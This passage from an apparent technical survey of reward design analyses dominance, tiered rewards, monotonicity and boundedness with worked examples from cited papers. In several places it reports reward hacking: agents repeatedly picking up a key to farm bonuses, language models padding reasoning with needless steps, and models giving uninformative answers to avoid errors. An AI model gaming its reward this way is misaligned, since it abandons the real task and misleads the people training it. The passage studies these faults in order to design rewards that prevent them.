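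$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

The components measure correct formatting, a correct final answer, overlap with reference reasoning steps, and consistency between reasoning and answer. If each lies between 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25. Without the gate, a wrong answer that matched every reference step could earn 0.96.

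The reward has dominance, but it can still give a much less accurate model a higher average. A model that is always right and formats every answer correctly, but never follows the reference steps in its reasoning, averages 0.35. A model that is right on a quarter of the problems averages 0.38 if it earns full marks for formatting on every problem and for reasoning on the ones it gets right.

### Several gates in one score

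Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, used gates to grade agents on 300 tasks in business software, such as buying stock and scheduling production to fill customer orders. They did not train an agent on the score, but it has the form of a shaped reward. It runs from 0 to 100, and a few serious faults trigger a "hard-zero" gate that sets it to 0. Otherwise, a plan that breaks any constraint gets only a quarter of the percentage of constraint checks that it passes. A plan that breaks none gets

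$$R = 25 + 0.6\,o + 0.15\,h$$

where o measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how close the plan comes to the best possible one, and h is the percentage of record-keeping checks it passes. A plan that breaks any constraint scores below 25, and a plan that breaks none scores at least 25.

The guaranteed margin is tiny. On a task with 100 constraint checks, a plan that fails one scores 24.75. In practice the gap is much wider, because plans that met every constraint averaged 93.4 for optimality, and a plan with that optimality score earns about 81 before its record-keeping is counted.

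Some tasks have two objectives, such as using as few suppliers as possible and then spending as little as possible. Rana and Ivanov rank these in the same way. A plan that misses the main objective gets an optimality score below 90, however little it spends, and a plan that meets it gets at least 90.

However, they did not rank optimality above record-keeping. On a task where the only objective is low spending, a plan that overspends by about 2% has an optimality score of 90 and earns 94 in total with perfect records. The cheapest possible plan earns 92.5 if it fails half of its record-keeping checks. The two parts trade off by weight, and only the constraints have priority over both.

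The hard-zero gates keep an agent from scoring by doing nothing. In some tasks, a supplier has cancelled or a production line has broken down, and the agent earns more for staying close to the existing plan. An agent that did nothing would stay closest, so the score is zero if the broken plan is still in place. In tasks where the agent has to accept or reject orders, another gate gives zero if it leaves all of them untouched. Rana and Ivanov confirmed that, on all 300 tasks, doing nothing scores zero and the reference solution gets full marks.

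### Tiers of states

Caps and gates limit the side rewards. Another approach is to do without separate side rewards and give each state a value according to how desirable it is. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, studied tasks with goals, obstacles and ordinary "background" states, where reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the run. Their condition for three tiers is

$$r_{\text{obs}} < \frac{r_{\text{back}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

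The middle term is the return from wandering among background states for ever. Call it B. From their proof, a run that reaches a goal after t steps returns

$$\gamma^t\, r_{\text{goal}} + (1 - \gamma^t)\,B$$

This is a weighted average of the goal reward and B, so it is always above B but falls towards B as the run gets longer. The same formula with r_obs in place of r_goal gives a value that is always below B. Every run that reaches a goal therefore outranks endless wandering, which outranks every run that hits an obstacle. The discount can't reverse this order, because the condition already accounts for the discount.

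The delivery robot would meet the condition at γ = 0.95 if it had no checkpoint bonuses and no time limit. Wandering forever would return −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2, which lies between the −1.01 it receives on the step when it crashes and the 0.99 it receives on the step when it delivers. At γ = 0.995, wandering forever would return −2.0, so the robot would do better to crash at once.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under a tiered reward, no policy Pareto-dominates the optimal one. One policy Pareto-dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of these. A policy that dominated the optimal one would reach goals sooner or more often, or hit obstacles later or less often, without doing worse on the other. Either improvement would raise the average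 return above that of the optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

This guarantee is modest because many pairs of policies can't be compared in this way. After 10 steps, policy A has delivered 60% of its parcels while policy B's are still on the way, but after 50 steps B is ahead with 70%. Neither Pareto-dominates the other, so the theorem doesn't determine which one a tiered reward should favour.

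Even so, it rules out faults that an intuitive reward can have. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for a small grid world with a goal, a lava square and moves that sometimes slip sideways. All of the rewards ranked lava below background and background below the goal, but 90.5% of them led to a policy that was Pareto-dominated by another. The exact share must depend on the range from which they drew the rewards, but putting the three values in the right order is clearly not enough to rule out a Pareto-dominated policy.

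With more than three tiers, for instance to mark subgoals, the condition becomes

$$r_1 < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,r_2 < \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 r_3 < \dots < \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{k-1} r_k \le 0$$

Zhou and colleagues found that tiered rewards usually led to faster learning than either a plain step penalty or a shaping term built from the same tiers, and adding tiers often helped further. But the values grow exponentially. With γ = 0.99, each tier is roughly 100 times worse than the one above it, and their five-tier example uses the values 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. When they rescale these to between −1 and 0, the two best tiers differ by only about one part in a million.

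They used γ = 0.5 in their experiments on the number of tiers to keep the values manageable. Even then, in a world of four connected rooms, every increase beyond five tiers made learning worse. They attribute this to tiers that the algorithm could no longer distinguish.

### An audit of a reward for partial progress

*Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents to complete computer tasks by typing commands. A final test determines whether the agent succeeded, and a set of smaller checks measures its progress. The paper's earlier reward was P/D_f, where P is the number of checks passed and D_f is a typical large number of checks for that family of tasks. This reward had no upper limit and included no separate bonus for completing the task.

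They audited 4,352 trajectories, of which 3,104 (71%) had failed. The failures received 50.09% of all the reward, partly because there were so many of them. A more direct sign of trouble is that 158 failures scored at least 1, when the average success scored 1.01. In 48 failed runs, the agent passed every progress check that ran but did not pass the final test.

Their replacement adds a success term S, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and squeezes the partial credit into a range below 1:

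$$R = S + \frac{P}{P + D'_f}$$

The fraction approaches 1 as P grows but never reaches it, so every failure scores below 1 and every success scores at least 1. Yang and colleagues rescored the same trajectories with this formula and adjusted divisors D′_f. The average score rose from 1.01 to 1.50 for successes and fell from 0.41 to 0.24 for failures. Failures now received 28.72% of the reward.

They point out that the new reward has no fixed margin and that maximising it isn't the same as maximising the success rate. The e/D ratio shows how little it guarantees about policies, and the other published rewards vary widely on the same measure:

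| Reward | Failures lie within | Successes lie within | e/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Repaired robot, without crashes | −0.5 to −0.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Yang and colleagues, new reward | 0 to just under 1 | 1 to just under 2 | about 1 |
| Rana and Ivanov, constraints met or not | 0 to just under 25 | 25 to 100 | 3 |
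| *StructReward* | 0 to 0.10 | 0.25 to 1.21 | 3.85 |

All five have dominance. But success rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 1 or more gives no guarantee about which policy scores higher. These are worst cases, and real runs are often closer together. For example, under Yang and colleagues' new reward, a success and a failure on the same task differ by exactly 1 if they pass the same number of checks.

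The rescoring shows how the reward treats existing runs, but not what an agent would learn from it. Yang and colleagues also trained a final stage with the new reward. It beat a version trained with the old reward on three of four task sets and trailed by 0.19 percentage points on the fourth. They say that isolating the reward's effect would still require matched training runs. Spacing between rewards that looks safe before training can also change when the algorithm rescales the scores during training.

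### Less reward for partial progress

Dominance limits the reward a failed run can earn, and an untrained agent produces only failed runs. If the delivery robot received its checkpoint bonuses only after a delivery, every run that timed out would return −0.5, whether the robot had explored the building or never moved, so the bonuses would no longer help it learn to make its first delivery.

*HaPRL* (2026) has this problem. It trains agents to answer questions about images by searching for evidence, and it multiplies a 0-or-1 score for the answer by a score for the quality of the search. Training compares several attempts at the same question, so if every attempt is wrong, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the better searches among them. The multiplied reward does help when every attempt is right, because the search score still separates careful work from a lucky answer.

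*SCOPE-RL* (2026) divides training into two stages to avoid this problem. The first stage breaks problems into parts and rewards partial progress, so attempts with the same final result can still receive different scores. The second returns to the original problems, giving wrong answers 0 and scoring right answers by the quality of their reasoning. The first stage's reward does not need dominance if the second stage corrects any bad habits the model learned from it.

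Yang and colleagues instead kept partial credit throughout and adjusted it by task family. For eight families in which failures had been scoring highly, they doubled the divisor, which halves the credit for a small number of passed checks. For nine families with long runs and low scores, they cut the divisor to a quarter. This raised the average reward in those nine from 0.23 to 0.32, but it also slightly increased the share of reward that went to failures. Average reward fell from 0.47 to 0.22 for agents that declared a task complete within ten turns and then failed it.

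### Harmful successes and harmless failures

Before doing this arithmetic, the designer has to decide what counts as a success. If the only classes are "delivered" and "not delivered", a reward that satisfies dominance must rank a delivery that injures someone above a run in which the robot gives up and harms nobody. This can't happen in the robot example, because a crash ends the episode. Hitting an obstacle ends the run in Zhou and colleagues' task too, with the same effect. Most real tasks have no such rule. Knox and colleagues list several things that matter in driving, including progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. They add that the weight of each depends on whose interests count.

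Rana and Ivanov's score contains a judgement of this kind. It treats leaving unrelated customers, suppliers and products alone as a record-keeping check, not a constraint. An agent that fills every order at the lowest cost but also alters unrelated records scores at least 85, while one that leaves those records alone but misses one customer's deadline scores below 25. A company that cared more about its data than about one late order would want the second agent to score higher.

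Treating harm as a separate class solves part of the problem. Suppose the delivery robot could collide with someone and carry on, and the designer ranks a delivery with a collision below any harmless failure. The best such delivery returns 1.3 minus the collision penalty, and the worst harmless failure returns −0.5, so the penalty has to exceed 1.8. With a penalty of 2, a robot that delivers as fast as possible but hits someone on one run in ten still averages 1.10, far more than a robot that stays parked. The trajectories are now ranked as the designer wanted, but the ranking doesn't set an acceptable rate of collisions. To set one, the designer has to choose an indifference point, which means deciding how many deliveries are worth one collision.

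## Monotonicity: more of what is wanted never pays less

Dominance only compares classes of outcomes, such as deliveries and crashes, so a reward can satisfy it and still be lower for the better of two deliveries. Monotonicity requires that an outcome at least as good as another in every respect never receives a lower reward. For example, a faster delivery must not receive less reward than a slower one that is otherwise the same.

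For one measured quantity, let r(x, z) be the reward when the quantity is x and everything else is z. If more of the quantity is good, monotonicity means

$$x' \ge x \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(x', z) \ge r(x, z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

For a bad quantity, such as the force of a collision, the reward must not rise as x rises.

When a reward depends on several quantities, it helps to flip the sign of the bad ones first, so that more is always better. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) then sets two conditions. If no quantity falls, the reward must not fall, and increasing at least one of the quantities alone must strictly raise the reward. Without the second condition, a reward that is always 0 would qualify.

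When one outcome is better in some respects and worse in others, monotonicity allows either to score higher, so a monotonic reward can still have serious faults. Every setting in the delivery robot's original reward has the right sign, yet crashing on the first step returns more than parking. The crashing run is worse in one respect but 49 steps shorter, so monotonicity doesn't rank the two runs, and it took a parity check to find the fault.

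*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) uses the term in an unrelated sense, to describe training rather than the reward. It studies whether training a model on a preference for one response over another widens the gap between their scores.

### Signs, derivatives and pairs

If the reward is a weighted sum of separate quantities, the designer can check monotonicity just by looking at the signs of the weights. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a language model to write peer reviews, fits its reward weights to human judgements of which review is better and constrains them to be positive. Without that constraint, a fit to noisy data could give a desirable quality a negative weight.

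For other formulas, the designer can calculate how the reward changes when one quantity rises slightly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) does this for a reward that scores a group of n reasoning paths. The simple version of the reward is the paths' average consistency minus their average volatility. Raising one path's consistency by Δc adds Δc/n to the reward, and raising its volatility by Δv subtracts Δv/n, so the reward changes in the intended direction regardless of the other paths' values.

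A second version treats each path as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and uses the length of the average arrow as the score. The paper concludes that this version behaves the same way in its setting, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that. Two paths with consistency 1 and volatilities of 0 and 1 (in radians) score 0.88. If the first path's volatility rises to 1, the arrows line up and the score rises to 1. A derivative check therefore has to cover every combination of inputs that the reward code may receive.

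When the reward is a program with many branches, the designer can run it on pairs of inputs that differ in one quantity. Software testers call the required link between the two outputs a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies, gives the general form:

$$r_i(x, y) \;\Rightarrow\; r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

Here P is the program, r_i relates the two inputs and r_o relates the outputs. For monotonicity, r_i is "y has more of the good quantity and is otherwise the same as x", and r_o is "P(y) is at least P(x)". The tester doesn't need to know the correct reward for either input, only that the reward for y should be no lower than the reward for x. A correct program must pass such a test, but passing doesn't prove that the program is correct.

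If the quantities take only a few values, a program can test every pair of neighbouring values, since any larger change is a series of these small steps. Otherwise it has to sample pairs. *Constraint-Bound Agnostic Bayesian Optimization* (2026) used 10,000 random pairs to test a model that predicts good solutions to optimisation problems. If that many independent pairs contain no violation, the true share of violating pairs is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But a learning algorithm searches for high reward instead of choosing outcomes at random, so it may still settle on a rare outcome whose reward is too high.

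Knox and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for whole trajectories. The designer takes a run that contains some bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and estimates the return of each version. If the worse run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

### Checks passed divided by checks attempted

Testing one quantity at a time can miss a fault when two quantities have to change together. An agent can't pass a check without attempting it. Suppose that a task has four checks, and the reward is the number passed divided by the number attempted:

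| What the agent does | Passed ÷ attempted | Passed ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one check and skips three | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Passes three checks and fails one | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Passes all four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second agent completed more of the task than the first but receives a lower reward. A sign check would miss this because the ratio correctly rises with each pass and falls with each failure.

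Whether this violates monotonicity depends on how the designer ranks a failed check against a skipped one. If the two are equally bad, the second agent is at least as good as the first on every check and better on two, so it must not score lower. If a failed attempt does damage that skipping avoids, the second agent is better on two checks and worse on one, and either agent may score higher.

The ratio also discourages further work. After P passes in A attempts, trying another check with probability q of passing changes the average reward from P/A to (P + q)/(A + 1). This is an improvement only if

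$$q > \frac{P}{A}$$

An agent that has passed everything so far can therefore never gain by continuing. Dividing by a fixed total removes the problem, as the last column of the table shows. Yang and colleagues' earlier reward for computer tasks used a fixed divisor for each family of tasks.

Factual writing has the same problem, because a model can raise the share of its claims that are true by making fewer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to minimise errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. One remedy divided the number of claims in an answer by the number in the original model's answer and capped the result at 1. The divisor no longer depends on how much the trained model writes, so an extra claim never lowers this term.

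Another remedy was to have a language model judge which of the two answers was more informative, but this did not increase the number of claims much. The paper's tentative explanation is that the original model's long answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones.

### Thresholds, length, products and double counting

A threshold is harmless if the reward only jumps upwards there. The reward can drop, however, when it switches to a different formula. Suppose a coding agent earns 0.1 for each test it passes, but once it has passed all ten it earns a speed score between 0.5 and 1 instead. Passing the tenth test can then cut the reward from 0.9 to 0.5. To find such faults, the designer can evaluate the reward just below and just above every threshold in the code. For a quantity that is good only up to a point, such as a car's speed, the designer tests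 monotonicity in the distance from the target.

Length penalties cause trouble because useful content takes up space. If an answer earns 0.1 for each correct point and loses 0.001 per word, a correct point that takes 120 words lowers the score by 0.02. Similarly, the delivery robot's checkpoint bonus offsets the penalty for ten steps, so a longer detour to collect one lowers the return. The signs are right in both cases, but the designer also has to check how much length or time a useful addition normally adds.

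Multiplying reward terms can break monotonicity when one of them can be negative. If a reward is quality times speed, then doubling the speed of a job with quality −0.5 from 1 to 2 lowers the reward from −0.5 to −1. Designers still have a reason to multiply. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that in a plain sum, many slightly positive scores can hide one dangerously low score. A sum also values improving a satisfactory term as highly as improving an unacceptable one. To address this, the paper transforms each term around a threshold so that gains above it count for less.

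*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) trains a model to rank lists of items. It combines several objectives with a geometric mean, so a low score on any of them lowers the reward sharply. It first raises any score below a small positive minimum to that minimum. Otherwise, a list that scored 0 on one objective would get 0 overall, however well it did on the others. With two equally weighted objectives and an illustrative minimum of 0.01, a list that scores 0 on the first gets 0.045 if it scores 0.2 on the second and 0.095 if it scores 0.9. The paper says its geometric mean doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

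Two terms can also measure the same outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. This makes the penalty larger than intended but doesn't break monotonicity, because both terms have the same sign. If their signs differ, the reward can fall as the outcome improves. For example, a car that gains 0.5 per kilometre for progress and loses 0.6 per kilometre for wear gets a lower total reward the further it drives.

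That reward would pass a check of each weight's sign, so the designer has to add up all the effects of one outcome before checking the sign. To remove the overlap, Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repair costs, and counting repair costs only once.

### Reward models

When the reward is itself a neural network, nobody can read its monotonicity off the weights. A study of trained policies shows how to set up a proof. Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, encoded two copies of the same network. The first copy receives an input X, and the second receives the same input with one feature i increased by d. A solver then looks for any permitted X and d that break the condition

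$$N(X) \le N(X + d\,e_i), \qquad d > 0$$

where N is the network's output and e_i means that only feature i changes. If the solver finds a case, the designer has a counterexample. If it establishes that no case exists, that is a proof for the whole range of inputs.

They applied this to a policy that allocates radio capacity to groups of mobile-network users. It had 19 inputs, a layer of 32 neurons and 30 possible actions. The solver proved that a weaker signal never reduces a group's allocation. It disproved a second property, that lower demand from other groups never reduces the allocation, by finding a counterexample that was not in the training data. The method took under a second for a network with two layers of 32 neurons and 15 actions, but it could take hours with more neurons, and reward models built from language models are vastly larger.

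A designer can instead build a network whose structure guarantees monotonicity. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) describes one that estimates how much a person values a bundle of items. The network has no negative weights, and each neuron's output stays level or rises as its input rises, so the estimated value can't fall when items are added to the bundle. This approach suits a reward with a few numerical inputs, but it doesn't help with a model that reads text, because no single input represents how correct the text is.

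For text, researchers can take a good answer and insert an error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested language models that judge mathematical reasoning this way. It took 720 solutions and made four faulty copies of each, corrupting the reasoning and the final answer separately. A program made all the edits, and every wrong number was close to the correct one, for example with two digits swapped. Each judge scored all five versions of every solution, so differences between solutions couldn't affect the comparison.

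*FormalRewardBench* (2026) does something similar with computer-checkable mathematical proofs. One kind of faulty copy swaps two hypotheses, and another surrounds an invalid step with plausible comments. *Reward Auditor* (2025) supplies statistics for paired tests of reward models. They measure how much the model's confidence changes when the input changes, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Because these statistics describe the average pair and a single reversed pair breaks monotonicity, a designer should also count the reversals.

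*TrustRoboReward* (2026) corrects reversals in the data used to train robot reward models, where scores from 1 to 5 may conflict with judgements of which of two runs is better. It changes the scores as little as possible to make them agree with the judgements. For example, if three runs deserve 2, 3 and 4 but received 2, 4 and 3, the correction changes the last two scores to 3.5 each, which reduces the total squared error from 2 to 0.5. The paper proves that, before the scores are rounded, the correction never increases this error if the judgements match the true order. But a model trained on the corrected scores may still make reversals.

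### Changing returns without changing their order

A designer may want to transform returns, for instance by taking square roots to reduce very high values. An increasing transformation keeps every trajectory in the same order, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose that one policy always returns 0.5, and another returns 1 on 60% of its runs and 0 on the rest:

| | Certain 0.5 | 60% chance of 1 |
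|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average square root | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The second policy has the higher average return, but the lower average when we take the square root of each return first. The square root raises 0.5 and doesn't change 0 or 1. Because a policy's score is an average, the ranking of policies depends on the distances between returns as well as their order.

Indifference points explain which transformations are safe. Take three returns a < b < c and their indifference point p, at which a certain b ties with a gamble between c and a, so that b = pc + (1 − p)a. A transformation f that preserves every comparison has to preserve this tie:

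$$f(b) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,f(a)$$

This puts f(b) on the straight line between f(a) and f(c), wherever b lies, so f has to be linear:

$$f(G) = \alpha G + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites von Neumann and Morgenstern for this result, which covers preferences over all possible gambles between trajectories. A square root may not reverse any preference between the gambles in a particular task, but the designer would have to know which gambles the task offers to be sure of this.

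Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe, and so is adding a constant once per episode. Transforming each step's reward in other ways is riskier because it can change the order of trajectories. For example, a trajectory with one reward of 0.64 scores higher than one with two rewards of 0.25, but after taking the square root of each reward, the totals are 0.8 and 1.0.

Multiplying only one term of a sum is also unsafe, because it can change which answer has the higher total. Suppose answer A scores 1 and 0 on two terms, and answer B scores 0 and 0.8. A has the higher total, but doubling the second term raises B's total to 1.6 and puts it ahead. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals can occur when training normalises the summed reward. It avoids them by normalising each term separately before adding.

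This is why the driving rewards that ranked a crash below parking could still give a car that crashes often a higher average return than a parked one. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, so a car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 4, which is better than parking. Changing the crash to −100 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the car's average to −1, which is worse than parking.

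### Log and sigmoid transformations of learned scores

Scores that a model learns from human comparisons usually have no natural scale. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

$$\sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The scores are then estimates of how reliably people prefer one response, and need not measure how much better it is. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, considered two responses that people would prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. In a standard form of training that penalises moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy for a score u is

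$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\gamma}$$

where γ here is the strength of the penalty, not a discount. With γ = 1, the raw scores multiply the odds of the 99.9% response relative to the other by 10, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. They proposed the transformation

$$u(y) = \log \sigma(r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}))$$

which reduces that factor to 1.01. Both versions rank the responses identically but lead to different policies.

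Subtracting the reference score is essential because the comparisons determine only differences between scores for the same prompt. If 5 were added to every score for one prompt, the scores would fit the data equally well but fall on a different part of the curve. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, and for harmlessness they used the score of a stock refusal.

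The logarithm also changes what a sum rewards. Suppose people prefer response A to the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and prefer response B 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. The raw scores of the two responses have the same total. After the transformation, training favours the balanced response, A, by a factor of about 1.8, which is the ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.45 × 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that people judge the two qualities independently. In the paper's experiments, the transformed sum improved both qualities more than the raw sum did at every penalty strength tested.

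A plain sigmoid, which designers also use to limit rewards, has a less consistent effect, because it can make safe choices score better among positive scores and gambles score better among negative ones. An even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, which is better than a certain 2, but after a sigmoid the certain 2 becomes 0.88 and the gamble averages only 0.75. An even chance of 0 or −5 averages −2.5, which is worse than a certain −2, but after a sigmoid the gamble averages 0.25 and the certain −2 becomes 0.12.

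Training for the best of several attempts has a similar effect. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to ordinary training on a reward that is transformed differently for each problem. If answers are either right or wrong, and the policy being trained is right with probability p, then training for the best of k attempts makes a right answer worth k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 4, that is about 2.9 on a problem with a 10% success rate and 0.004 on one with a 90% success rate. A right answer still earns more than a wrong one, but hard problems receive far more weight.

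The choice of curve matters less when training can simply pick the highest-scoring response. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) starts from rewards that rank each response against others, and proves that, as the penalty for leaving the starting policy approaches zero, many increasing transformations of these rewards lead to the same policy. The proof requires nearly continuous rewards and a curve that isn't flat at the top. With a stronger penalty, the shape of the curve does affect the resulting policy.

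### The measured quantity and the wanted one

All of these tests apply to what the reward measures. If the measurement can fall while the wanted quantity rises, even a reward that is monotone in the measurement will be lower for a better outcome.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan show that no monotone reward can produce some outcomes when the measurements are too coarse. For example, suppose an agent can divide one unit of effort between two activities, x₁ and x₂, and the reward depends only on x₁ + 2x₂. Any reward that rises with this total is highest when all the effort goes into x₂. A designer who wants x₁, or an even split, can't get it by choosing a different increasing function and needs a measurement that separates the two activities.

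Rewards for factual writing have the same problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one published reward, FactGRPO, rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because its accuracy term outweighs its relevance term. In another, KnowRL, two of the three terms gave no signal on open-ended questions. One depended on tags that the model never produced, and the other looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which the questions didn't supply. The requirement that something strictly raise the reward is useful because a term that never changes can't violate the basic monotonicity condition.

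*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model on factual precision alone. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the number of supported claims rose too, so the model did not simply write less. But its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because its facts were less relevant, according to the paper. Adding a relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. A version that gave much more weight to detail made 88% more factual claims than the original model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

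A reward that measures only coverage has the opposite fault, because a response can cover more of a marking scheme by including unnecessary or false material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that models exploited such a reward, and it added a term that requires each part of a response to be necessary and correct.

Progress measures can also reward the same progress more than once, as the delivery robot's original checkpoint bonus did. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives failed runs partial credit for matching steps of a successful run, but only when a match goes further than any already credited. Removing that rule lowered overall success by 3.6 points to 90.1%.

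## Boundedness: limits on single rewards and on whole returns

Monotonicity constrains the order of rewards but not their size, so a reward of 1,000 per checkpoint is as monotonic as one of 0.1. Boundedness keeps the size within stated limits. A designer can limit a single reward, the total that one term adds over an episode, or the whole return, but a limit on one of these may do little to limit the others.

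### Limits on a reward, a term and a return

Suppose that no single reward is larger than M, whether positive or negative. In an episode of at most T steps, the return then satisfies

$$|G| \le T M$$

An endless task has no T, but a discount below 1 still gives a limit, because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ):

$$|G| \le \frac{M}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, the return can reach 100 times the largest single reward, and with γ = 0.999, 1,000 times. Without discounting, the return on an endless task can grow without limit, however small the largest single reward is.

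Both formulas assume that every step pays the maximum, so they often give limits that are far too wide. The repaired delivery robot's largest possible reward on one step is 1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 1.09, and over 50 steps the first formula allows a return of 54.5. But the robot can deliver only once. Adding up a separate limit for each term gives a much better answer:

| Term | Lowest total | Highest total |
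|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 1.00 |
| Checkpoints | 0 | 0.40 |
| Step penalty | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Crash | −1.00 | 0 |
| Whole return | −1.50 | 1.39 |

The lower limit is exact, since a crash on the last step can give a return of −1.50. The upper limit is slightly above 1.30, the return for the fastest delivery.

### Small rewards that repeat

A term that adds 0.1 per event never produces a large single reward, but ten events add up to as much as a task reward of 1. If the event can happen every other step, the term can add 50 to the return of a 1,000-step episode. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, the same repetition adds about 5 to the discounted return, and without a discount the total grows without limit. The delivery robot's original checkpoint bonus had this fault.

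Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door task described earlier, with a fixed bonus for events such as picking up the key. An agent could earn the bonus again by dropping the key and picking it up again. In all 20 training runs, the agents learned to repeat the rewarded events, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. Their bonuses totaled about 77 per episode, while the task's own reward never exceeds 1.

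Language models can exploit the same fault when a reward model scores each step of their reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model could earn an excessive return by repeating unnecessary steps, and it tested two remedies. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so an extra step can never add to the return. The other, called Delta, pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. If the steps score p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and the last step's score is left out, the payments are

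$$(p_1 - p_2) + (p_2 - p_3) + \dots + p_{K-1} = p_1$$

All the middle scores cancel, so the total is the same however many steps the model adds.

*Stop Summation* (2025) uses the lowest step score, instead of the sum, as the value of a solution, which keeps that value within the range of a single reward. In its example of training on the sum, the model learned to write only thinking steps and never solved the problem.

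### What a bound guarantees

A bound on the shaping terms limits how much they can cost the task. Suppose that they always add up to between F_low and F_high over an episode. Let π_R be the best policy for the task reward alone and π* the best policy for the shaped reward. Then

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi^*) \le F_{\text{high}} - F_{\text{low}}$$

This is because π* scores at least as high as π_R on the shaped reward, so shaping must offset any shortfall on the task relative to π_R. That offset can't exceed the full range of the shaping terms.

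For the repaired robot, the shaping terms add up to between −1.50 and 0.39, a range of 1.89. The task reward is at most 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing. If the delivery reward were 10, the best policy for the shaped reward would have a delivery rate at most 19 percentage points below the best possible. As with dominance, the guarantee is more useful when the task reward is larger relative to the side terms. If a term is unbounded, there is no F_low or F_high for either calculation.

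Bounds also limit how far a language model can move from its starting policy. Training that penalises this movement, as described earlier, weights each response by e^{r/β}, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If every reward lies between 0 and B, no response can become more than e^{B/β} times as likely as before. With B/β = 2, for example, a response that starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on the average shift of the whole policy, and use B as a setting to control how much the policy can change.

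### Saturation

A bounded reward has to fit every distinction it makes into a fixed range. The simplest bound is a cap, min(r, B), which gives the same reward to every outcome with r above B. A cap never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, so it keeps the basic form of monotonicity, but it breaks the strict form, in which every improvement raises the reward.

A sigmoid is strictly increasing, so in theory it avoids this conflict, but its increases become tiny as the score rises. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to its sigmoid, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. In 32-bit floating point, the sigmoid of any score above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so an implementation can fail a test of strict monotonicity.

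How much this matters depends on whether the agent produces outcomes in the flat region and whether the scores there are accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy matters most at the highest scores. They assume the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training then weights a response with score u by e^{u/β}, so at 1/β = 10 a top response has about 148 times the weight of a median one. When a reward reversed the order of the best responses, quality looked acceptable after light training but fell with further training. When a reward ranked only the top 10% correctly, results were still close to the best possible.

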